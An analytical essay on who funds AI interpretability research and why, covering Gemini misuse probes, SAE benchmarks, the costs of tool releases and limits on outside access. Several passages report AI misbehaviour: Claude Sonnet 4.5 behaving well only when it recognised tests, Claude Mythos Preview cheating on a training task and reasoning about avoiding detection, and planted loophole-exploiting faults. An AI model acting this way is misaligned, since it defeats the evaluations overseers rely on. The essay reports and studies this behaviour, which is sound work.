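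Google DeepMind offers better evidence of a return. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, worked on probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. Theirs estimate whether a user is asking Gemini, Google's AI model, for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind multiplies the activations x at each of the n positions in a text by a set of trained weights w and averages the results:

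score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

If the probe's score is above a threshold, the company can step in before the model answers. The probe adds very little to the running cost because it uses activations that Gemini already computes to answer the user. Having a second, equally capable language model check every conversation could double that cost.

The averaging works poorly on very long text because a short harmful request hidden in a huge amount of ordinary code hardly changes the average. The simple probe missed 99 per cent of such attacks. The design the team selected takes a weighted average over ten neighbouring word fragments at a time and keeps the highest score anywhere in the text, and it missed 3 per cent.

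The researchers then used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version of this setup had a lower error score than Flash alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much to run. The error bars are wide, so the accuracy gain is uncertain, but the saving is so large that this matters little. The team reports that its findings informed the probes Google now runs on the version of Gemini its customers use.

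This shows that probes cost less to run than another safeguard, but the comparison leaves out the cost of the research. It also does not show that anyone pays Google more because Gemini has probes. Probes explain little, since they can flag a request as harmful without revealing how the model represents harm. They are a product of applied interpretability research, and Arrow and Nelson gave little reason to expect a shortage of applied research.

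The design also reflects the priorities of a company with many ordinary users. When Kramár and colleagues chose the probe's threshold, they counted a false alarm on an everyday request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That is reasonable when attacks are rare, but the public might prefer a different balance. The selected probe missed 42 per cent of the attacks that another Gemini model had disguised as stories, while Flash alone missed 21 per cent.

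The project also illustrates absorptive capacity. Other researchers had already published a probe that uses a running average to handle long texts. When Kramár and colleagues tested it on their own data, it wrongly flagged 75 per cent of a set of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Anyone at Google could have read about the probe, but finding this problem took a team with its own data. The team then published its own designs as a case study for other developers, who can learn from them in the same way.

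Developers could also use interpretability to find faults in a model before releasing it. Amodei described an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. He thought such tests would probably become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to release its most capable models. The experiment suggests that the tools could save developers time or money, but Amodei did not report how much they saved, and the teams were looking for a planted fault.

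Amodei's advice would limit that saving. He recommended that developers treat interpretability like a hidden exam and avoid consulting it too often during training, which might otherwise produce a model that passes the check without being sound. A company that followed this advice could not use interpretability as freely as engineers use a debugger.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes a fault that a developer might pay to avoid. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive behaviour. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the problem became apparent only when users reported it. Goodfire argues that OpenAI's methods had given it little insight into what it was changing inside the model. That may well be right, but interpretability tools might still have missed the fault, and Goodfire sells such tools. Its argument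 shows why developers might want them. How much customers pay for them, and whether they buy again, would be much better evidence of commercial value.

### Profit or concern about safety

There is little evidence that interpretability brings in revenue directly, and people who follow AI safety have argued online about whether developers fund it for profit. One side compared it to the space race. They argued that NASA received so much money in the 1960s partly because rockets and satellites were also useful to the military, and that interpretability similarly attracts more money than other safety research because understanding a model should help a developer make it more capable.

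Others doubted both halves of the comparison. Less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and about as much went on spacecraft, which had little to do with missiles. They also argued that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major advance in capabilities that would not have happened otherwise. They thought developers fund it because it offers well-defined projects on which researchers can tell fairly quickly whether they are making progress, and because it looks like familiar machine learning to the people who approve budgets. A company's choice of projects may also depend on which good researchers are available and what interests them.

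Defenders of the commercial explanation replied that the benefits might be real but hard to trace. Chris Olah's work influenced the way many people think about neural networks, and some of those people went on to build better models. Sceptics reasonably answered that a company has less reason to pay for a benefit that is thinly spread and hard to attribute, which is essentially the argument for public funding. Defenders could still point out, as Rosenberg did, that some companies plan many years ahead.

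Developers also have commercial reasons to fund interpretability research even if it doesn't improve a product. Safety work can attract talented staff and make a company look responsible to regulators. Interpretability also teaches young researchers skills they could later use in ordinary engineering jobs, so a developer might treat it as a way to find recruits. One participant doubted that Google DeepMind thinks this way, and guessed that direct commercial value accounts for less than half of the funding for safety staff at companies that say they want to prevent an AI takeover. The participant based this guess on personal experience, and neither side had budget figures to support its case.

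The Gemini probes make it harder to argue that interpretability has no commercial use, but they do not settle the dispute, because they make a safety measure cheaper. A company that cared only about profit might want cheap safeguards to satisfy customers and regulators, but one that cared only about safety would also want them so that it could afford to check every conversation.

A developer's motive affects how much research it will buy. If the largest developer in the example cared about the public's gain as much as its own, it would buy ten units alone, as many as all four developers would buy together for profit. Concern about safety could therefore close much of the gap without public money. But a change of leadership or a bad year could end that spending even if the research was still valuable to everyone else.

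## Why some think access or method matters more than money

The arguments so far assume that more money would produce some useful research, whoever spends it. Some researchers outside the big companies reply that a bigger grant would not get them access to the models they most want to study. Others doubt that the methods are good enough to deserve more money from anyone.

### Models that outsiders cannot open

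In March 2025, while the US government was preparing its AI Action Plan, four American researchers sent it *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025). They complained that American companies were stifling the field by keeping outsiders away from their models' internals. Their main example was reasoning models, which work through a long internal monologue before they answer. OpenAI had invented these models, and the researchers considered its versions superior. Yet they reported that most research on how such models work had focused on R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because OpenAI let nobody outside see its models' computations. They gave no count of papers, but their explanation is easy to believe, since anyone could download R1.

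The usual alternative to a closed model is to publish the weights, which lets anyone copy them. Bau and colleagues proposed an arrangement in between, in which a researcher would send code to the company's servers to read or change the model's activations as it runs. The weights would stay private, and the company could monitor the code and limit how much data the researcher took away. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research facility that Bau directs, already works this way.

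The limit on downloads matters more than it might seem. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of d numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, to produce an output y = Wx. Someone who collects d sufficiently different inputs as the columns of a table X, and the matching outputs as the columns of Y, can recover the weights exactly:

W = YX⁻¹

If d is 10,000, the activations from 10,000 word fragments, about the length of a long magazine article, could be enough. A company that let researchers download activations freely would therefore give away its weights a piece at a time. If it strictly limited downloads, researchers would have to do most of their work on the company's servers, including training SAEs, and somebody would have to pay for the computing time.

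The submission therefore recommends sustained federal funding for interpretability as well as access to models. It also recommends computing resources from three government departments and agencies, and a working group at the standards agency NIST to write a technical standard for access. Bau runs a facility that would receive some of the funding, and McGrath co-founded Goodfire, which could sell more if it had access to more models, though these interests don't make the argument wrong. A standard alone would not oblige OpenAI to give outsiders access, and a company that worried about leaks, or about what outsiders might find, could ignore it.

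An ordinary research grant pays the researcher, who has no way to make a developer cooperate. In principle, a government could use its money to get access, either by paying developers to host outside researchers or by refusing to purchase models that no one independent of the developer had examined.

### What an open model can stand in for

The complaint about reasoning models soon became less accurate. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss, so researchers no longer had to rely on Chinese reasoning models. The larger one was well behind OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, which the company released two days later without its weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, rates the larger gpt-oss model at about 141 and GPT-5 at 150. Meta, which Bau and colleagues had singled out as the only American company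 releasing large models openly, did not release the weights of Muse Spark, its April 2026 model.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The test is generous because the open model counts as caught up if it wins in only 5 per cent of the comparisons that allow for uncertainty in the scores. When the researchers required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months.

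Epoch AI thinks its figures may understate the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private, and closed developers do not always release their most capable models. The lag also varies by subject, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. Even so, open models are now good enough for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for anything economically valuable, but that the newer Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money.

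A lag of four to seven months is short by the standards of academic research. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores slightly higher than GPT-5 did eight months earlier. American grants can take so long that someone who applied on the day GPT-5 came out to study a model that capable might have had an open one before the money arrived. Lack of access to closed models is therefore a fairly weak excuse on general questions, such as how networks store concepts or whether a new tool works at all.

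Access matters much more when the question is about one particular model. Two models trained quite differently can get the same benchmark score, and researchers can't tell from the score how their internals differ. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic faced such a question when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. The team found a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test, and when they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

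An outsider with an open model could have developed the same technique and shown that it works, but could not have learned that Anthropic's zero was wrong. Independent research is most useful to a regulator when it checks a developer's claims about its own product, and outsiders cannot do that without access. Unless access changes, public money for outside researchers would therefore help a lot with general questions but only a little with checking closed models.

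### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Access is useful only if researchers know what to do with it. In 2025, several groups found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than much simpler tools. The most widely noticed result came from Google DeepMind, which had worked extensively on SAEs and released hundreds of them.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a task with an obvious practical use, detecting whether a user's request to a chatbot is harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request. Others only looked harmful, for example because they asked how many words a nasty sentence contained. The main test used another 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks the probes had never seen. They expected SAEs to do well on these requests because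 a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar requests and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe based on the single best SAE feature could not fit its training data. A probe based on about 20 features fit that data and did well on new requests of the familiar kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

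The SAEs did help the researchers notice a flaw in an early version of the experiment. One of the best features for finding harmful requests seemed to respond to question marks. All the questions in the data were harmless, so a probe could score well by looking at punctuation. The researchers fixed the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could spot such problems about as well.

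Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in it. They did not think SAEs were useless, and Google DeepMind has since released a second large set of them. They also admitted that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case another method could have outperformed even a perfect SAE.

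*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test by a group mostly at Stanford University. It uses 500 concepts from the published labels of Google's SAE features. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept. The researchers then compared ways of detecting the concept in Gemma 2's activations, and ways of steering the model to include it in its answers. Another language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the user's request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

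One of the simplest competitors, difference-in-means, averages the activations over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that do not:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations from the two kinds of text. To detect the concept in new activations h, the method computes h·w. To steer the model, it replaces h with h + αw, where α sets the strength.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
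|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Retraining part of the model (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
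| Counting words, without looking inside the model | 0.914 | not tested |

The SAEs did worse than difference-in-means at both tasks, and asking the model to include the concept worked far better than steering it with an SAE. The detection scores are somewhat suspect, because a method that only counts words scored 0.914. Many of the concepts must have been quite shallow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published labels favour concepts tied to particular words, and say this partly explains why the SAEs did badly.

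Later work suggests that the labels were a large part of the problem with steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and label SAE features, and got close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA. LoRA's average in the original results was well below an ordinary prompt's, but Google's SAEs apparently contained features much more useful than those the first test had found. A funder who believed this result would spend more on labelling existing features and less on training new SAEs.

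There is also evidence that SAEs have a problem better labels could not fix. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. The conference version of their paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that three of the four leading designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of what researchers want it to find. Artificial data may differ from a real model in ways that matter, but researchers can't run the same check on a real model because they don't know its true features.

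### The argument for spending less

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue against mechanistic interpretability as a whole, the attempt to explain a model through its individual neurons and circuits. They want the field to put fewer resources into this work and to plan on the assumption that it will fail.

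Hendrycks and Hiscott argue on theoretical grounds that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out some of what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If so short an explanation were enough, they say, nobody would have needed such a large model. They expect it to leave out mostly the unusual cases, where accidents are most likely. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should study large patterns, as meteorologists do when they predict the weather without tracking every molecule.

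Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to more than a decade of disappointments. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model's decision, but they barely changed when researchers in 2020 replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. In 2021, other researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different set of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, but their explanation worked less well when they slightly changed the format of the question. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

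The compression argument is a strong objection to trying to explain a whole model, but a much weaker one to trying to answer a single question about it. For example, the question of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it recognised a test has a short answer, even though the model is enormous. Most of what developers and regulators want to know is probably closer to this than to a complete account of the model.

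Their alternative is representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to control the model. It also requires access to activations, so it counts as interpretability in the broad sense, and the disagreement is partly about which interpretability research to fund. Representation engineering is not clearly better. In the table above, linear artificial tomography, a method from the original paper on representation engineering, steered the models slightly worse than SAEs did. Difference-in-means, a similar method, did better than SAEs but still much worse than a prompt.

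### What the field's defenders answer

Potts co-wrote *AxBench*, so he knows how badly SAEs can do, but he is optimistic about interpretability as a whole. He responds to the argument from complexity by saying that neural networks are deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. Determinism does not make a system simple, but researchers can stop a model at any step, change one number and run it again, which biologists cannot do with a living thing.

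He also disputes that interpretability has a poor track record. Research on induction heads, parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for another type of language model. Research on how models keep track of word order helped make today's very long inputs possible. These examples are convincing, but he counts a good deal of ordinary engineering analysis as interpretability, and a sceptic could reasonably disagree with that.

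In August 2025, Potts conceded most of the point on safety. He could not name a case in which interpretability had clearly made AI safer, and he credited most gains to testing models' behaviour, adjusting their training and building robust software around them. He said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term. He would still invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expected those tests to start failing as the stakes rose. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 tests later failed in roughly the way he predicted, and looking at the model's internals helped to repair them, so he would have a better example now.

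In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that its own results led it to move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now starts from problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on tasks that stand in for those problems. The team's main example is the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Gemini probes also fit this approach, since they grew out of the observation that simple linear probes work remarkably well.

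Some researchers objected online that this way of choosing projects would steer people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and would probably have done worse work if they had considered only plans likely to prove useful within ten years. Defenders of the team answered that most progress comes from small steps towards solving known problems. Nelson's argument about basic research implies that both sides could be right, because a company does well to prefer practical projects, but society then has to find someone else to pay for the rest.

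Developers still do basic research, however. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a new technique to find the concepts that Claude could put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does. They call this set of representations the J-space. In an example from Anthropic, which paid for the research, "France" appears in the J-space and the model can then use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it could still hold a normal conversation but lost what the company calls its "higher-order cognitive functions".

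This striking result is hard to reconcile with the claim that looking inside models yields nothing. It doesn't yet answer Potts's complaint, because understanding how a model reasons silently doesn't by itself make the model safer. It could eventually help, since researchers might find a model's unstated plans in its silent reasoning.

The paper also shows how much outsiders still depend on the developer. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the technique on an open model. This is useful evidence that the method works elsewhere, but it cannot confirm what Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude. Anthropic did invite comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists whose theory of the human brain had inspired the research. Their *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) describes several rounds of discussion with Lindsey while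 the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Most outsiders get much less access than this. But Anthropic chose whom to invite, and it invited them after its researchers had decided what to study.

### Paying for methods that might fail

The negative results on SAEs and similar methods make the value of these methods more uncertain, but do not establish that it is zero. If it were, nobody should subsidise them, however many people could use the findings for free. The uncertainty strengthens Arrow's argument from risk for public funding, but that argument is too broad on its own, because it would justify spending on any long shot. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that interpretability also has to compete with other safety research that might do more good for the same money.

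How a funder spends its money may matter more here than how much it spends. As an invented example, suppose a new method has a 10 per cent chance of working and would bring society $400 million if it did. Applying it to large models would cost $50 million, while a $5 million trial would show whether it works.

| Plan | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Apply the method straight away | 0.1 × $400M − $50M = −$10M |
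| Run the trial, then apply the method only if it works | 0.1 × ($400M − $50M) − $5M = $30M |

In this example, the method is a good investment only if the trial is run. Real trials are less conclusive. Smith and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to judge how much to conclude from one success or failure, because a method that fails at one task may suit another. Still, the example suggests that doubts about SAEs are a better argument against funding ever larger sets of them than against funding new ideas and fair tests.

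Fair tests also greatly benefit other groups, since one group's negative result can keep every other group from repeating the mistake. A company that sells a method has little reason to pay for research that might discredit it. To its credit, Google DeepMind published its disappointing results anyway, and Open Philanthropy paid for part of *AxBench*. The Stanford group needed Google's open models and SAEs to run that test, so Google had supplied the materials that outsiders used to find fault with its tools.

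Potts says that if he thought it was too early to invest in understanding models, he would hope someone else was taking the opposite bet. A developer that reasons this way is free-riding, like the smaller developers in the earlier example.

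## Whether developers' open releases supply what outsiders need

Google and other companies have published SAEs and similar tools. If open releases reliably gave outsiders what they needed, governments would have much less to pay for.

### What the companies have released

Google has published the two most complete sets of interpretability tools. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, which has more than 2,000 SAEs, counting versions with different levels of sparsity, and covers every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. Anyone may copy, change or sell the SAEs if they credit the source. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3 and adds transcoders for every layer. Google DeepMind knows of no larger open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory.

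The newer set also includes cross-layer transcoders, which imitate all of a model's MLP layers together. A feature read at one layer can contribute directly to the output of later layers, which helps when a model spreads one concept over several layers. Google DeepMind trained these transcoders only for the two smallest models, probably because of the cost. Doubling the number of layers in a model makes its transcoder roughly four times as large.

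Anthropic has mostly released methods. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder and traced which features led to a particular answer. The result is an attribution graph, a partial map of the steps between the input and the output. A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) then announced a free library that draws these graphs for open-weight models. Its graphs for Gemma use transcoders from Google's first release.

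Alibaba's model team, Qwen (2026), announced the largest Chinese release on 30 April. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes SAEs for every layer of seven models and presents them as tools for product development. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English request partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the SAE features by how active they were, found a strongly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. They also used SAE features during training to discourage language mixing. A company with such uses has a reason to train SAEs even if nobody else wants them.

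Goodfire doesn't train frontier models, but it has published SAEs for other companies' models. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers two of Meta's. OpenAI published SAEs for its old GPT-2 model in 2024. In 2025 it released small language models trained so that most of their weights are zero, which makes their circuits easier to follow.

| Release | Date | Models covered | Contents | Licence | Left out or held back |
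|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAEs | June 2024 | GPT-2 small | SAEs and code | Open source | The SAE for GPT-4 |
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B and part of 27B | Over 2,000 SAEs, one set of transcoders | CC-BY-4.0 | All but three layers of the 27B model; Gemini |
| Goodfire's Llama SAEs | January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | An SAE for one layer of each | Described as open source | Other layers; features judged harmful, at least in the hosted version |
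| Goodfire's R1 SAEs | April 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (671B) | Two SAEs for one layer, with example texts | Described as open source | Other layers |
| Anthropic's circuit tracing | May 2025 | Open-weight models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Library and web interface | Described as open source | Transcoders for Claude |
| OpenAI's sparse circuits | 2025 | Small models built for the purpose | Models and code | Open source | Tools for the models behind ChatGPT |
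| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | SAEs and transcoders for every layer | CC-BY-4.0 | Cross-layer transcoders above 1B; Gemini |
| Qwen-Scope | April 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35B | 14 groups of SAEs, covering every layer | Qwen's own, with conditions | The in-house training text; the 397B model |
| Anthropic's natural language autoencoders | May 2026 | Several open-weight models | Code, trained models and a demo | Open code | The versions for Claude |

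B and M stand for billions and millions of parameters.

### Tools for small models and tools for flagships

None of these releases lets outsiders study the internals of a closed model that the releasing company sells. Google's releases cover Gemma but not Gemini, and Anthropic's cover other companies' models but not Claude. The largest model Qwen-Scope covers has 35 billion parameters, while Qwen says its hosted service, Qwen3.5-Plus, corresponds to a model with 397 billion. Alibaba has published that larger model's weights, so others could train SAEs for it.

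Companies do have tools for their closed models. Lieberum and colleagues noted in 2024 that some of the best-known SAE research, by OpenAI and Anthropic, used proprietary models. A more recent tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates a model's activations into a written description, which researchers can check by using another model to rebuild the activations from the words alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic describes using the tool on Claude Mythos Preview after the model had cheated on a training task, and finding internal reasoning about how to avoid detection. Anthropic also used it to find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reply in other languages to questions asked in English.

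The public demonstration works only on open models, so outsiders cannot use it to check what Anthropic found in Mythos Preview.

Developers usually keep their flagship models closed to outsiders. The main exception is R1, which was DeepSeek's best reasoning model. Its weights were public, so Goodfire could train SAEs on it without DeepSeek's help. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced the first public SAEs for R1. But R1 was too large for most independent researchers to run, as Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* acknowledges, so Goodfire added databases of the texts on which each feature was most active. Researchers could use these to guess what a feature meant without running R1, but not to test the effect of changing that feature.

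Goodfire later trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains the engineering in detail and invites readers to a demonstration, but does not offer the SAE for download. A company that sells interpretability has a commercial reason to keep some of its best tools private, but this SAE would have been unusually useful to outsiders.

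### What a release costs

GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and Gemma Scope used over 20 per cent as many. Google DeepMind (2024) gives the cost another way, as about 15 per cent of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B. Google trained that model on about 8 trillion tokens, or word fragments, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. The two figures therefore agree closely:

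0.20 × (3.14 × 10²³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²² operations

0.15 × 6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.5 × 10²² operations

An H100, a common Nvidia chip for AI, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Lieberum and colleagues got about half of the theoretical maximum out of their own Google chips in one well-tuned case. If the H100s ran at half speed, the number of hours would be:

(6.3 × 10²²) / (5 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 35,000 GPU-hours

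A hundred H100s could do this in about two weeks at the project's best-case efficiency. The whole project was probably less efficient than that, so the true figure would be higher.

The table below assumes $3 per GPU-hour and $20 per terabyte of storage per month. These are round numbers, and a large customer might pay much less. Gemma Scope stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22.5 petabytes (PB).

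| Item | Amount | Cost at the assumed prices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, computing | 35,000 GPU-hours | $105,000 |
| Gemma Scope, storage | 22.5 PB | $450,000 a month |
| Gemma Scope 2, storage | 110 PB | $2.2 million a month |
| One layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, collecting activations | 480 GPU-hours | $1,440 |
| One layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, storage | 33 terabytes | $660 a month |

The computing for Gemma Scope would use about a fifth of a $500,000 research grant, and storage would use up the rest in less than a month. One month's storage for Gemma Scope 2 would cost more than four such grants.

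The storage figures probably overstate what Google paid. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. At the prices assumed here, regenerating them is cheaper. The activations from one point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 110 terabytes, which would cost $2,200 a month to store. Running the model over the same 8 billion tokens again would take about 80 GPU-hours, or $240, if the chips ran at half speed. Google must therefore have had much cheaper storage than a cloud customer, or much less efficient computing than this estimate assumes. An outside team renting disks could avoid most of the bill by generating activations as needed, though adjusting and retraining an SAE would then take longer.

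The table leaves out staff, who may have cost more than the chips. *Gemma Scope* has ten authors. If five people had worked on it full-time for six months, at a hypothetical $400,000 a year each, their time would have cost $1 million. The table also leaves out any failed runs that Google did not count, the software for feeding data to the chips fast enough, and the cost of training Gemma itself.

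Skilled engineers can also save a lot of money. Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking in six hours, using ten machines with eight GPUs each. It estimates that a simpler approach on the same machines would have taken closer to a week. A full week would have cost about $40,000 at the assumed price, nearly 30 times as much as the six-hour run.

These figures suggest that tools for one layer are cheap even for a very large model, and that the expense comes from covering every layer thoroughly. Rough coverage of every layer can also be cheap. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* trained an SAE for each of the 64 layers of a recent Qwen model, using 110 million tokens of code. Gemma Scope used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each SAE. If the Qwen project went through its text once, it needed less than a two-thousandth of Gemma Scope's computing, and that amount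 would cost a few hundred dollars at most. Its SAEs are probably less accurate and may not suit ordinary text, but they would be good enough for some research.

### How much outsiders use the releases

Google DeepMind says its first release made safety research possible, including studies of hallucination, secrets that a model knows but doesn't reveal, and ways to train safer models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the newer release to study what further training changes inside a model. Companies also use one another's work. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a joint project in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two non-profit groups, Decode Research and EleutherAI, reproduced and extended circuit tracing.

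Download counts are weak evidence of how much outsiders use these releases. Hugging Face, the website that distributes most of the files, does not track downloads for Goodfire's R1 SAEs or for the main page of Gemma Scope 2, where Google DeepMind keeps links but no weights. Its list of Goodfire's models apparently showed 39 likes and 55 recent downloads for the Llama 3.3 70B SAE. That is few downloads for a tool meant to speed up a whole field, but one download can serve a whole laboratory, and many people explore features in a web browser without downloading anything.

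It is harder to show that outsiders needed these releases to make their discoveries. Lieberum and colleagues argued that the cost of a comprehensive set of SAEs limited research outside industry, and the storage figures support this. Circuit tracing, for example, benefits from such a set because it needs tools for every layer. But a university that wanted to study one layer of a small model could probably have trained its own SAE. A release is therefore worth much less to its users than the number of users multiplied by what Google spent, since most of them would never have bought the whole set.

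Several groups have trained their own SAEs or transcoders. *REINS-SAE*, which accompanies a paper accepted for a 2026 conference, provides SAEs for every layer of two Qwen3.5 models, including a 4B model that isn't in Qwen-Scope. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026) trained transcoders for a 4B Gemma 3 model that Gemma Scope 2 also covers, perhaps because the team needed them before Google released its own. Hansen shared the company BluelightAI's cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3, which work with Anthropic's circuit-tracing library. Neuronpedia's *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b* page lists SAEs from Fudan University for a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

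These projects are evidence that outsiders can do some work without a big company's SAEs. They also show that the companies often do not supply the model, text or type of tool a study needs. Most of the projects involve small models, however, and it is much less clear who would pay to cover every layer of a trillion-parameter model thoroughly.

### Who keeps the shared software working

A trained SAE is a file of numbers, and researchers need software to use it. TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda started before he joined Google DeepMind, lets researchers read and change a model's activations. SAELens, which Joseph Bloom started, trains SAEs and loads existing ones. The page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* shows how to load the company's tools with SAELens, and Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* lists Alibaba's SAEs in SAELens by layer.

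Neuronpedia is an open-source website where people can browse features, steer models and draw attribution graphs. Its developer, Decode Research, added a faster engine for running experiments in August 2026. The site hosts Google's demonstrations and several of Anthropic's newest methods, including the one Gurnee and colleagues used to find Claude's J-space. When the site added natural language autoencoders, Lin and Chanin (2026) described a new collaboration with Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders* and invited others to contribute.

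In the paper on Gemma Scope 2, Google thanks Bloom and two members of Neuronpedia's staff for demonstrations, software and teaching materials. Anthropic credits Decode Research with connecting its circuit-tracing library to Neuronpedia. Neither company mentions a payment, so the acknowledgements don't show how much of the site's upkeep the companies fund.

Google, Anthropic and Alibaba would all lose something if Neuronpedia closed, as would hundreds of people who have never trained an SAE, but each company can hope that another will pay for the software. A funder could protect tools that many others have already paid to create by spending a modest amount on a small team. This is probably a better use of public money than duplicating Gemma Scope, unless the companies already cover the full cost.

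Live experiments on Neuronpedia also need computing time, which is limited. Neuronpedia lets visitors browse Alibaba's features in *Qwen Scope* but has not enabled searches that run the model, and it asks people who want them to contact the team. Even when a developer has released everything else, someone still has to decide which models get that computing time.

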